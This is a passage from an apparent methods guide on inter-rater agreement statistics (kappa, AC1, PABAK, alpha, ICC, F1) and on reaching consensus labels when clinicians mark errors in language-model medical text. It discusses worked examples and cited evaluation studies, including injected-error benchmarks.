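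Krippendorff's alpha measures whether the labels distinguish one section from another. The adjudicators gave 228 labels, 202 "error" and 26 "no error". Two labels drawn at random from all 228 would differ 20.3% of the time. Two labels for the same section differed almost as often, 19.3% of the time. The published 95% interval for alpha, −0.12 to 0.27, is compatible with anything from no shared discrimination to a modest amount. Cohen's kappa would be between 0.04 and 0.13, depending on how often each adjudicator chose "error" in the 22 disputes.

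PABAK is the kappa these adjudicators would have at the same raw agreement if both labels were equally common and both people marked the same number of errors. AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet introduced, estimates how often raters agree after excluding agreements due to guessing, and it assumes a particular theory of how people guess.

The choice of agreement statistic can reverse a comparison. Fact-checkers in the same study judged 203 sections. Both found an error in 118, neither found one in 19, and they disagreed on 66.

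| | Medical adjudicators | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| AC1 | 0.76 | 0.47 |
| Positive agreement | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Negative agreement | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Alpha | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The medical adjudicators score higher in four rows and the fact-checkers in two. Since the groups judged different sections and the intervals for alpha overlap, these results don't show that either group is more reliable. De Vet and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a study of joint damage, where rheumatologists had higher raw agreement when they knew the order in which X-rays were taken, but higher kappa when they did not.

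### The dispute over AC1 and prevalence-adjusted kappa

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, starts from a table in which two raters both said "yes" to 118 of 125 people, disagreed about seven and never both said "no". They agreed on 94.4% of people, yet a statistic closely related to kappa was −0.03. Gwet argues that this result contradicts common sense and attributes it to kappa's assumption that any label may be a guess.

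AC1 therefore assumes that a rater knows the right label for some units and flips a coin for the rest. If either rater flips a coin, the two agree half the time, so chance agreement is half the probability that at least one of them is guessing. Nobody can observe that probability, so Gwet approximates it by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average rate at which the raters say "error". This approximation is 1 when both labels are equally common and close to 0 when one is rare. Chance agreement is then 2π(1 − π), or 0.202 for the medical adjudicators.

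Gwet tested the idea in a simulation where about 95% of units belonged to one category and each rater guessed on 5% of units. Kappa fell short of the "true" reliability by 32% to 39%, depending on the sample size, and AC1 by less than 1%. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* also finds AC1 steadier than kappa when one label dominates. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 for this reason to compare people's and language models' ratings of search results.

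Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that AC1 compares raw agreement with 2π(1 − π), which is exactly how often two unrelated raters with the same label rate would disagree. Kappa compares raw agreement with expected agreement. As one label becomes rarer, chance agreement becomes more likely, but AC1 goes up. In their example, two raters each say "yes" to 90% of units and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible with those totals. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. They also discount Gwet's simulation, because its "true" reliability comes from the same theory of guessing as AC1. They leave open whether AC1 has some separate use.

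Under Gwet's own model, the simulated case has a "true" reliability of 0.95 and an expected kappa of about 0.64. The raters know the answer 95% of the time, so 0.95 fairly describes their knowledge. But a third of the labels they give in the rare category are wrong, because even a few coin-flip guesses among the many common units produce a lot of false alarms. If that category is "error" and the labels will be used to test an automatic judge, 0.64 is more useful as a warning.

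A stricter test compares the two careful raters from the first table of this section, at 2% prevalence, with two people who each mark a random 2% of sentences without reading them.

| | Careful raters | Random markers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.916 | 0.922 |
| AC1 | 0.955 | 0.959 |
| Positive agreement | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.42 | 0 |

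PABAK and AC1 both put the random markers slightly ahead. For rare errors, then, neither can establish that the raters recognise the same ones.

Byrt and colleagues wanted researchers to report prevalence and bias beside kappa, so that readers could see why it was low. Erdmann and colleagues go further and recommend replacing unadjusted kappa with a coefficient like PABAK when one category is very rare, partly because kappa then has large standard errors and depends heavily on prevalence. PABAK avoids both problems, but with two labels it is just raw agreement on another scale. An agreement of 81% always gives a PABAK of 0.62, however the labels are distributed, so PABAK adds no evidence beyond the raw agreement.

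In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts labelled parts of graphs and called nearly all of them "correct". They agreed on 92.6%, with a kappa of 0.067. The study attributes the low kappa to the skewed labels and says PABAK "confirms that observed disagreements are rare", which the raw agreement had already shown. It also presents as reassuring the 95.7% agreement between its language-model pipeline and the experts. If the experts used two labels at similar rates, these figures imply that they called about 4% of items incorrect. A program that always answered "correct" would then have agreed with them about 96% of the time.

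*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) interprets the same pattern in the opposite way. Three language models checked whether medical answers had certain features, and for one feature nearly all the labels were "false". Raw agreement was high but kappa was low, so the study concludes that the models did not agree on *which* answers had the feature. This is the better interpretation for anyone counting or locating rare errors.

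AC1 can be high even when the raters never agree that a category is present. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of personality disorders that helped to make AC1 popular, reports several disorders with a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.890. Ten patients would give these values if one rater diagnosed the disorder in one patient and the other rater in none. On Landis and Koch's scale, 0.890 would be "almost perfect", but Vach and Gerke say that the scale should not be applied to AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* makes the same point.

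### When the raters change from unit to unit

Cohen's kappa is designed for the same two raters labelling every item. Many clinical studies instead draw two or three raters per note from a larger group. "Rater A" is then whoever came first for each note, so there is no single person's label rate from which to calculate chance agreement.

Joseph Fleiss's version of kappa (1971) pools all the labels. Suppose three of nine clinicians label each of ten sentences. All three mark two sentences, two mark another, one marks a fourth, and nobody marks the other six.

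1. On the eight unanimous sentences, every pair of raters agrees. On the two split sentences, one pair in three agrees. Average agreement is (8 + 2/3) / 10 = 0.867.
2. Nine of the 30 labels are "error", so chance agreement is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58.
3. Fleiss' kappa is (0.867 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.68.

Unlike the usual formula, Krippendorff's alpha does not require the same number of labels for every unit. It therefore suits a dataset like the first-pass labels in *Beyond Majority Vote*, where many answers had between two and eight annotators. Alpha also corrects slightly for sample size. For the ten sentences, alpha is 0.69.

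Because of pooling, these coefficients do not give a higher value when raters have different label rates (the second paradox), so pair 2's value drops from 0.26 to 0.19 and pair 1's from 0.13 to 0.12. The first paradox remains, since rare errors lower Fleiss' kappa and alpha just as they lower Cohen's kappa.

Software can also report a misleading confidence interval for Fleiss' kappa. The standard variance formula assumes that raters agree no more than by chance, so it is unsuitable for confidence intervals, as Gwet explains in *Large-sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, though people often use it for them. Resampling whole notes to estimate the interval avoids the formula.

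### F1 for highlighted text

When raters highlight free spans of text, there is no fixed count of correct negatives, which is required to calculate kappa. Positive agreement can still be calculated because its formula, 2a / (2a + b + c), uses only the errors that both raters marked (a) and those that only one marked (b and c). It is the same as F1, the usual score for automatic detectors. F1 between two raters is the harmonic mean of one rater's precision and recall, with the other's highlights as the reference labels. Swapping the raters does not change it.

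Two raters each highlighted two stretches of the 100-word note from the section on error categories, with one stretch in common. Their F1 is 2 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.50. Kappa is 0.38 if the units are the note's ten sentences and 0.50 if they are all 5,050 possible stretches. As the number of unmarked units grows, kappa approaches F1, so F1 is the natural choice for free spans.

F1 does require a rule for what counts as the same highlight. Suppose one rater marks "amlodipine 10 mg daily" and the other marks "10 mg". If only exact matches count, neither highlight has a match and F1 is 0. If any overlap counts, F1 is 1. If the highlights are scored word by word, F1 is 0.67, because they share two words and contain four and two words respectively. All three values are valid, so a published F1 is hard to interpret without the rule. F1 also has no correction for chance, and it falls as errors become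 rarer. For the careful raters described earlier, it would be 0.88 with errors in half the sentences and 0.44 with errors in 2%.

### A kappa of 0.36 and a reliability of 0.945

Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, report two figures that seem to contradict each other. In their FRAIT project, 31 clinicians from Flanders each checked 30 summaries of Dutch discharge letters, answering 61 yes-or-no questions about layout and 33 about content for every summary. Cohen's kappa between pairs of clinicians ranged from 0.07 to 0.56, with a median of 0.36. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which measures the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the things rated, was 0.945.

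Prevalence can't be the main reason for the gap, though Deschepper and colleagues use it as a partial explanation. Most answers were "yes", which lowers kappa, and they argue that the ICC stays high because it depends on the variation between items. But for yes-or-no labels, a single-rater ICC is nearly the same as kappa. Banerjee and colleagues note that one version is algebraically equivalent to Scott's pi, the two-rater form of Fleiss' kappa. Rare answers would therefore lower both. The layout answers were also more lopsided than the content answers (prevalence index 0.77 against 0.55), yet their ICC was higher.

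The likelier explanation is that the two figures describe different things. An ICC can refer to one rater or to the average of a whole panel, and averages are more reliable because individual quirks cancel out. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k raters is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. Starting from 0.36, it gives:

| Raters averaged | Reliability of their average |
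|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.85 |
| 31 | 0.95 |

With 31 raters the result is 0.946, almost exactly the published ICC. The ICC of 0.908 for the content questions corresponds to 0.24 for one rater, which matches the Fleiss' kappa of 0.240 for "content correct" against everything else.

Both figures can therefore be correct. If another 31 similar clinicians checked the same summaries, much the same share would answer "yes" to each question, even though any one clinician's answer is a poor guide to another's. Clinicians also gave each summary an overall grade from "very bad" to "very good", and the ICC for these grades was 0.776. The same reasoning gives an ICC of about 0.10 for one clinician, so a hospital that asked a single doctor to grade summaries would learn very little from the grades. The ICC for a panel of 31 is also not evidence that ratings are reliable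 in a study with two raters per note.

Averaging ratings also can't fix unclear instructions. Agreement on content was lowest for medication, partly because raters understood instructions such as "show temporary medication" differently. In one case, the model listed vitamin D as "unchanged" although the discharge medication did not mention it, and some raters called this a hallucination. If 20 of 31 clinicians read an instruction one way, the next 31 may well split similarly. The average would then be reliable even though clinicians still disagreed about what counts as an error.

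### What to report

The full table of counts is the most useful thing to publish, and for two raters and two labels it has only four numbers. When different units have different raters, the equivalent is the number of units that received each combination of labels. Readers also need to know how the team chose the units, because a kappa calculated on passages chosen because they looked suspicious does not apply to ordinary text.

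Beside the table, a team should report raw agreement and the agreement for each category, especially "error". It should also report one chance-corrected coefficient, chosen before labelling, with a confidence interval that allows for sentences coming from the same note. This coefficient should be Cohen's kappa for a fixed pair of raters, and Fleiss' kappa or alpha if the raters change. The team may add PABAK or AC1, but should not substitute either for that coefficient or interpret either using its verbal scale. If the team reports an ICC, it should state whether the figure is for one rater or for the panel's average.

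A report of the medical adjudicators' agreement could read: "Two adjudicators judged each of 114 sections, most of them selected because earlier labels conflicted. Both found an error in 90, neither found one in 2, and they disagreed on 22. Raw agreement was 81% (95% interval 73% to 88%). Agreement was 89% on 'error' and 15% on 'no error'. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05 (−0.12 to 0.27)."

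## Turning disagreements into consensus labels

Two specialists in dental radiology worked separately through 200 cases and named the most likely diagnosis in each. They agreed on 193, with a kappa of 0.96, and discussed the other seven until they agreed. In *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026) then used the diagnoses as reference labels to test five language models.

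The kappa had to come from the labels the specialists gave before discussion, because afterwards it would have been 1 even if they had started with 60 disagreements. Researchers should keep those first labels alongside the consensus labels. They show who changed their label in each dispute, and another team can use them to settle the disputes by a different rule. Researchers can also use them to estimate how many errors both raters missed.

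Kappa calculated from the raters' first labels measures agreement between individual raters, not the reliability of the consensus labels. Measuring that reliability would require a second pair of raters to label and discuss the same text independently of the first pair.

### Ways of settling a dispute

Medical researchers had to resolve disagreements between experts long before language models. Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, reviewed 81 studies in which several experts decided each patient's diagnosis because no single test could establish it. Only 29 explained what happened when the experts disagreed.

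| How the experts settled disagreements | Studies |
|---|---|
| Discussion until they agreed | 12 |
| Another expert | 10 |
| More information about the patient | 3 |
| Majority vote | 2 |
| Averaging the experts' ratings | 1 |
| Counting the disease as absent | 1 |
| Not reported | 52 |

**Discussion** takes both raters' time at once. It works well for slips, because one rater can point to the line in the transcript that the other overlooked. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had two final-year medical students mark hallucinations in 200 hospital summaries written for patients, half by doctors and half by language models. The work took each student 70 hours, or about 21 minutes per summary. They marked the text separately and then went through their labels together.

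In the doctors' summaries, each student gave up about 15% of their labels during the discussion. In the models' summaries, the first student gave up 43 of 123 labels (35%) and the second 17 of 118 (14%). The first student may have raised more false alarms in those summaries or may have been easier to persuade, and the counts are consistent with either explanation.

A pilot study gives another reason for caution. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts assessed eleven descriptions of patients with suspected neurodegenerative disease, first alone and then in a meeting. Average consensus rose from 52% to 94%, but the experts' average confidence, which was 85% before the meeting, did not rise. Some may have conceded without being convinced, even though a facilitator made sure that everyone could speak and asked for arguments.

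Bringing in **a third, senior clinician** takes less of everyone's time, because this person reads only the disputed units. The obvious risk is that the senior clinician's view prevails because of rank. Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, combined a senior clinician with an **evidence search**. Two physicians from the relevant specialty independently judged answers from seven language models, without knowing which model had written them. Kappa was 0.90 for diagnoses and 0.85 for questions about medical records. For each disagreement, the team searched UpToDate, a clinical reference work, and PubMed, a database of medical papers, and reached a consensus with a third senior physician from the same specialty.

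A junior physician can cite published evidence against a senior colleague's opinion, although the senior physician may still decide which evidence counts. A team could measure the senior physician's influence by having them write down a label before the discussion starts. Searching for evidence is also slow, and it can only settle questions about medicine, not whether a patient said "ten days" or "three weeks".

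**A majority vote** requires no meeting, so raters can't persuade one another, but a third rater has to label every unit, including the undisputed ones. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), a study outside medicine, three annotators marked each text, and a word or part of a word counted as hallucinated if at least two of them had marked it. This rule has a weakness, because it counts a missed error as a vote that there is none. The table shows what happens if three raters work independently.

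| Share of errors each rater finds | At least one rater finds it | At least two find it | All three find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99% | 90% | 51% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| 20% | 49% | 10% | 1% |

If each rater finds fewer than half of the errors, a majority vote finds even fewer than a single rater. Voting does remove most false alarms. If three raters each wrongly mark 2% of sound units, independently of one another, at least two will mark the same sound unit only about 0.1% of the time. For errors that are easy to overlook, it is better to have someone review everything that at least one rater marked.

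In **Delphi rounds**, experts give their ratings anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then rate again. *Recommendations for Medical and Mental Health Care in Assisted Living* explains that anonymity is meant to prevent social pressure and conformity to a dominant view, and that 75% agreement is a common threshold for consensus. Experts can't defer to a senior colleague they can't identify, but they can still move towards the majority because they see how the group answered. The method is also slow. The three rounds in *Consensus statement from the 2025 Delphi panel on cerebral microdialysis* ran from late April to mid-November. A team could reasonably use Delphi rounds to define its error categories or settle a few dozen difficult cases, but not to label thousands of sentences.

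Some teams keep one rater's labels. In the dental study by Geduk and colleagues, two raters classified 600 of the models' answers as correct or incorrect and disagreed on 26, including 20 where the disagreement was about synonyms or terminology. The team had decided in advance to use the first rater's classifications. This requires no extra work and neither rater has to persuade the other, but any habit of the chosen rater directly affects the results.

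### Why four oncologists disagreed

Many disagreements disappear when someone reads the two answers side by side. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) tested a language-model system that answers questions from the records of patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors often treat for years. To get reference labels, they gave 500 questions about 100 patients to four oncologists, with two answering each question independently. They recorded a reason for each disagreement.

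The two oncologists gave the same answer to 326 questions (65.2%). Kappa was 0.69 for questions that needed a single document, 0.60 for those that required combining documents over time, and 0.57 for those that required applying clinical criteria, such as whether a patient was eligible for a treatment. A senior haematologist then settled the disputes, which added another 143 questions to the final set.

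| Reason for adjudication | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The answers were equivalent | 56 | 39.2% |
| One rater made a slip that would not change a clinical decision | 52 | 36.4% |
| The answers had different consequences for treatment | 12 | 8.4% |
| The question or the record was ambiguous | 10 | 7.0% |
| One rater gave no answer | 8 | 5.6% |
| Both were right, but at different levels of detail | 5 | 3.5% |

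The oncologists would have agreed on 77% of the questions if equivalent answers and those that differed only in detail had counted as agreement from the start. Only 12 of the 500 questions had clinically significant disagreements. So the 65.2% partly reflects how the raters could phrase their answers, and a stricter answer format might have avoided some of the adjudication. The same probably applies to error labels when two categories overlap.

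The remaining 31 questions were excluded because both oncologists had declined to answer 29 of them and the haematologist declined to answer the other two. Of these, 21 came from the 200 questions of medium difficulty, 10 from the 100 hardest and none from the 200 simplest. The system's answers matched the reference labels 79.6% of the time, but that figure excludes the questions that experts thought the record couldn't answer, so it doesn't measure whether the system would recognise such questions, as it should, or confidently make something up.

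The senior haematologist who drafted the questions and trained the oncologists also settled every dispute, without a second reviewer. About 30% of the final labels therefore depend on one person's judgement.

The haematologist later reviewed 115 answers on which the system differed from the reference labels. In 11 cases the reference label was wrong and the system was right, and in another 39 both answers were defensible. This review could not find wrong reference labels that the system's answers matched. A second oncologist reclassified 46 of the 115 cases without seeing the first classification, and agreement between the two classifications had a kappa of 0.667 across six categories.

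### What first-pass raters miss

Joe Cecil and Marjorie Freedman designed *Beyond Majority Vote*, the 2026 study mentioned in the previous section, to look for errors that the first raters had missed. It covers 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. For 140 of them, the researchers told the model to insert a factual error. The study treated each section, meaning a stretch of text between line breaks, as one unit.

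1. First-pass raters labelled the sections. They were medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers. At least two people had labelled each of 1,741 sections that made some claim. They disagreed about 402 of these and were unanimous on 1,339, but in only six did they all see an error.
2. An automatic judge, GPT-5, checked the sections for errors and gave a short reason each time.
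3. The researchers collected 834 sections for adjudication. These were the 402 disputes, 389 sections that only the judge had flagged, 35 in which nobody had found an expected inserted error, and eight in which first-pass raters had found an error that the judge missed.
4. At least one medical expert and at least one fact-checker reviewed each section. The 21 medical experts received $130 an hour and relied on what they knew. The 156 fact-checkers received about $30 an hour and had to look for a trustworthy source.

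The medical experts found errors in 692 of the 834 sections, and the fact-checkers found errors in 596. Cecil and Freedman added the adjudicated labels to the unanimous first-pass labels and scored the individual raters and the judge against the combined labels.

| Whose labels | Reference labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One first-pass rater | With medical experts' decisions | 87% | 21% |
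| One first-pass rater | With fact-checkers' decisions | 75% | 20% |
| Automatic judge | With medical experts' decisions | 90% | 71% |
| Automatic judge | With fact-checkers' decisions | 90% | 80% |
| Automatic judge | Unanimous first-pass labels only | 2% | 83% |

A single first-pass rater marked only about one in five of the errors in the adjudicated labels. The last row shows how this can distort a benchmark. The unanimous labels contained only six errors, so anything else the judge flagged counted as a false alarm. A team using only those labels would have rejected the judge as useless. Against the adjudicated labels, nine out of ten of the same judge's flags were correct.

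Medical professionals missed most errors in the first pass. Measured against the medical experts' decisions, their recall was 12%, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the medical professionals could rely on memory. The comparison is rough because the groups read different sections. Overall impressions were also unreliable, as most of the longer answers that first-pass raters considered fully accurate contained at least one section with an error.

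The recall of 20% is partly due to a change in what counted as an error. First-pass raters were told they did not have to check references, whereas the medical experts could count a non-existent publication as a minor error. Of the sections where the medical experts found an error, 21% had a reviewer's comment about citations. But many of the missed errors were serious. In 35% of their initial judgements, the medical experts saw an error that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

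The judge's scores are also somewhat inflated, because its own flags helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw. When Cecil and Freedman reran GPT-5 nine times without adjudicating the new flags, its median precision against the medical experts' version was 82% and its median recall was 67%. Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, reached 83% and 59%. Some of the new "false alarms" may be real errors that no adjudicator has reviewed. Because the pool consisted mostly of suspicious sections, the adjudicators' decisions don't measure how often ordinary chatbot text is wrong.

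### Comments that change an expert's mind

The medical experts first judged each section without seeing the earlier reviewers' comments, although the form told them that some reviewers had noticed issues. They saw an error in 65% of these first judgements. After reading the comments, they changed "no error" or "needs more research" to "error" in another 20% of cases, so these changes made up nearly a quarter of their error labels.

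The form made experts more likely to switch from reporting no error to reporting one. Only experts who had not yet reported an error had to give a second judgement, and the question began with "Assuming the comments are correct". Experts who had wrongly reported an error were not prompted to reconsider, although they could go back and edit earlier answers. A more neutral form would have every expert answer again and judge whether the comment itself was right.

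The judge's comments were sometimes helpful. One answer listed ulcerative colitis as a cause of greasy stools, and a medical expert saw nothing wrong. After reading the judge's comment that the disease is limited to the colon and doesn't usually cause greasy stools, the expert admitted the mistake.

In another case, a chatbot answered that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue. A first-pass rater objected. The fact-checker looked at major hospitals' websites, found no mention of this and labelled the claim a fabrication. The medical expert labelled it correct, as a possible complication in some patients. The fact-checker had treated the claim's absence from a few general websites as evidence of an error, while the medical expert relied on knowledge that a reader can't check.

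Cecil and Freedman also applied their method to MedExpert, an existing dataset in which experts had marked errors in chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. The judge flagged 65 sections where the original raters had marked no errors, and medical experts confirmed an error in 51 of them (78%). Some of these errors were trivial, such as a claim about stirrups during amniocentesis, a test that samples the fluid around the baby. Others could do harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the procedure.

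The adjudicators also reviewed 59 sections in which MedExpert recorded an error but the judge had found none. They upheld only 32, so by their standards the original labels included some mistaken errors as well as missing others. But they did not follow MedExpert's guidelines and had a broader idea of what counts as a factual error, and Cecil and Freedman warn against treating the exercise as an audit of that dataset.

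### Errors that nobody marked

An adjudicator who reads only disputed units never sees the errors that both raters missed, such as the penicillin allergy in the invented consultation. But the first labels can be used to estimate roughly how many there are, with a method called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose rater A finds 30 real errors and rater B finds 25, with 15 in common.

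1. B found 15 of A's 30 errors, or half.
2. If B finds half of all errors, B's 25 errors are half of the total, so there are 50.
3. Together the raters found 30 + 25 − 15 = 40 different errors.
4. Both therefore missed about 10.

The estimated total is the number of errors A found times the number B found, divided by the number both found. This estimate assumes that B is no more likely to find an error because A found it. That is rarely true, since some errors are obvious and others are subtle. If both raters find all the obvious errors, their lists overlap a lot, and the formula underestimates how many errors they both missed.

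If some of the 15 shared errors were so obvious that nobody could have missed them, the formula applies only to the subtle errors. If 10 were obvious, A found 20 subtle errors and B found 15, with 5 in common. That implies 20 × 15 / 5 = 60 subtle errors and 70 errors in total.

| Obvious errors that both raters were sure to find | Estimated total | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 10 |
| 5 | 55 | 15 |
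| 10 | 70 | 30 |
| 12 | 90 | 50 |

All four rows fit the same counts of 30, 25 and 15. Two raters' labels can't show which row is right, so the simple estimate of 10 is best treated as a minimum when some errors are harder to spot than others.

In the study by Hegselmann and colleagues, 114 hallucinations remained in the models' summaries after the discussion. The first student had found 80 of them and the second 101, including 67 that both had found. The formula gives an estimate of 80 × 101 / 67 ≈ 121 hallucinations in total, so the students missed about seven. For the doctors' summaries, it gives an estimate of about 25 missed, in addition to the 286 found.

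False alarms have the opposite effect and inflate the estimate, because two raters seldom share them. The students' counts from before the discussion would have given an estimate of at least 173 errors in the models' summaries, compared with 121 afterwards. Capture-recapture therefore needs the first labels to show who found each error, and adjudication to remove incorrect marks.

F1 can give a similar estimate. If two raters mark equally many errors and all their marks are right, the share of errors that both missed is (1 − F1)². Bedi and colleagues report that F1 between clinicians marking hallucinated sentences ranged from 0.44 to 0.80 across datasets, which would mean that both clinicians missed 4% to 31% of the errors. These estimates are rough because each clinician marked only 2 to 32 sentences per dataset, and they are again probably too low.

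A more direct check is to have another clinician carefully review a random sample of the sentences that both raters passed. If this clinician finds six errors in a sample of 300 from 3,000 sentences, the raters probably missed around 60 in all. An automatic judge can help by suggesting where to look, as GPT-5 did for Cecil and Freedman, but someone still needs to read a random sample to find errors that the judge also misses.

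### One label, several opinions or a statistical model

A single consensus label per unit is easy to use because the team can report one error rate and one score for an automatic judge, but it doesn't show how close the decision was. If three of five clinicians consider an inference an error, a judge that accepts the inference is scored as wrong under a majority vote, even though two clinicians also accepted it. If the team keeps all five labels, it can give the judge partial credit or report its score separately for unanimous and disputed units.

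Doctors disagree often enough for this to matter. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbot answers met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Consistent differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in the labels, and excluding seven outliers' votes barely changed the rate of disagreement.

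Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Giving raters more information may therefore prevent some disputes, though missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation. After accounting for differences between physicians and between criteria, 81.8% of the variation in the labels remained unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this remainder to the individual cases, but it also includes physicians' slips, because each physician judged a case only once.

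Keeping several opinions makes sense when clinicians have read the same facts and judge them differently, for example on whether an omission matters. It makes less sense when one rater notices a wrong dose and four overlook it, because the dose is wrong even though only 20% of the raters marked it. The labels alone don't distinguish these cases, so adjudicators should ask the raters who passed a unit whether they missed the problem or saw it and disagreed, and record the answer beside the label.

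The third option is a statistical model. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed the best-known one in 1979. It belongs to a family called latent class analysis, which Bertens and colleagues mention as an alternative to expert panels. The model treats the true label as unknown and estimates it together with each rater's accuracy:

1. Start with a provisional label for each unit, such as the majority vote.
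2. Use these labels to estimate how common errors are, how many each rater finds and how often each rater raises a false alarm.
3. Use those estimates to calculate the probability that each unit contains an error.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the new probabilities until the results stop changing.

Suppose the model estimates that 5% of sentences contain an error. Rater A marks 80% of errors and 1% of error-free sentences, while B and C each mark 40% of errors and 2% of error-free sentences.

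| Who marked the sentence | Majority vote | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| A only | No error | 61% |
| B only | No error | 12% |
| B and C, but not A | Error | 81% |
| Nobody | No error | 0.4% |

When only A marks an error, the mark is more likely right than wrong, because A rarely raises false alarms and the others miss most errors. A majority vote would have discarded it. The model also works without a meeting, so rank and persuasion don't affect the label.

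Two raters with two labels produce a table with only three independent proportions, but the model has five unknowns (the prevalence and two accuracy figures for each rater), so many different answers fit equally well. Three raters provide seven proportions for seven unknowns, which is just enough in principle. If errors are rare, the estimates would still be unreliable unless the sample is large.

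The standard model also assumes that raters' mistakes are independent given the true label. If A, B and C all misread the same instruction, the model treats their shared mistake as correct and overestimates the accuracy of all three. If they all overlook a missing allergy, the model estimates a 0.4% chance of an error there.

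## What clinicians' agreement on injected errors shows

When researchers insert errors into the text themselves, they know the location and type of each one, including any that every rater overlooks.

Injecting errors also gives researchers many examples of rare types. The 450 notes in Asgari and colleagues' study contained only 20 causality errors, so a team that wanted 100 naturally occurring ones would need about 2,250 notes, each read by two doctors. Farrow and colleagues produced more than 9,000 altered answers for one benchmark for about $270 in model fees.

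An altered text also comes with an original that differs from it in one place. If an automatic judge consistently scores the two differently, the error must be the reason. Natural errors don't allow such a controlled comparison, because answers with errors also differ from answers without them in topic, style and length. Length alone can matter, since Farrow and colleagues found that grading criteria caught injected errors less often in longer answers.

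Injecting an error into a text only guarantees that someone made a particular change. The change may not be an error, it may not matter to a patient, and the rest of the text may contain other errors. Teams ask clinicians to check some of these things, and what the clinicians' agreement means depends on which ones they were asked to check.

### Exam questions, hospital notes and X-ray reports

Ben Abacha and colleagues made the errors in MEDEC in two ways. For 3,360 of the 3,848 texts, four annotators with medical backgrounds started from board-exam questions that each described a patient and offered several answers. They discarded faulty or ambiguous questions, then added a wrong answer to the description to create an error, or the right answer to create a correct text. They also checked that the rewritten version was faithful to the original. An error in these texts is therefore an answer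 that is wrong according to the exam's answer key.

The other 488 texts are real hospital notes. Four medical students put errors into 244 of them by replacing a medical term with a similar but wrong one. Each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note, and the student had to justify it in writing. This rule makes it more certain that the change is an error, but it excludes mistakes that nothing else in the note contradicts. The wrong amlodipine dose in the invented consultation would not qualify, because the note mentions the dose only once.

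Two people independently checked each hospital note for leftover names and other identifying details, and a third settled their differences. Ben Abacha and colleagues give no figure for agreement on the errors themselves.

Ma and colleagues also built most of MedErrBench from exam questions, in English, Chinese and Arabic. They kept each question's right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, and had language models write both answers into full clinical cases. Clinicians contributed real cases for error types that the exams lacked. Language researchers then removed unnatural or invented content, and two clinicians independently reviewed every case and its error label.

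Ma and colleagues report that the clinicians never proposed conflicting corrections. The clinicians could still have disagreed about which cases had problems, because the team revised a case if either clinician flagged it, and a flag from only one of them did not count as a conflict. In the Chinese cases, one clinician found problems in 5% and the other in 6.5%. If the second clinician flagged every case that the first did, their kappa was 0.86. If they flagged entirely different cases, it was −0.06, even though raw agreement would still be 88.5%.

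An earlier paper, *ReXErr* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), used GPT-4o to put errors into chest X-ray reports. With the help of three radiologists, the researchers drew up twelve error categories, including false findings, wrong locations and typing errors. They gave GPT-4o three categories at a time and told it to put an error in every sentence if possible.

One clinician then compared 100 altered reports with the originals and judged that a person or an AI model could realistically have made the errors in 83 of them. Agreement can't be calculated from one clinician's judgements, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 74% to 89% for the proportion that were realistic. The clinician also judged whether the errors were realistic, not whether they were important. For example, one altered report in the paper misspells "endotracheal", which is a realistic error but probably wouldn't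 harm anyone.

### How Farrow and colleagues chose their 117 pairs

To test grading rubrics, Farrow and colleagues needed errors that clinicians would consider important. They produced them in five steps:

1. A language model, o3, answered 500 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians.
2. Two other models decided which of 13 error types could fit each answer. A dosage error, for example, needs an answer that discusses medication. Both models had to agree.
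3. Another model inserted an error of the chosen type. The team repeated this step with three different models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Qwen3.6-Flash).
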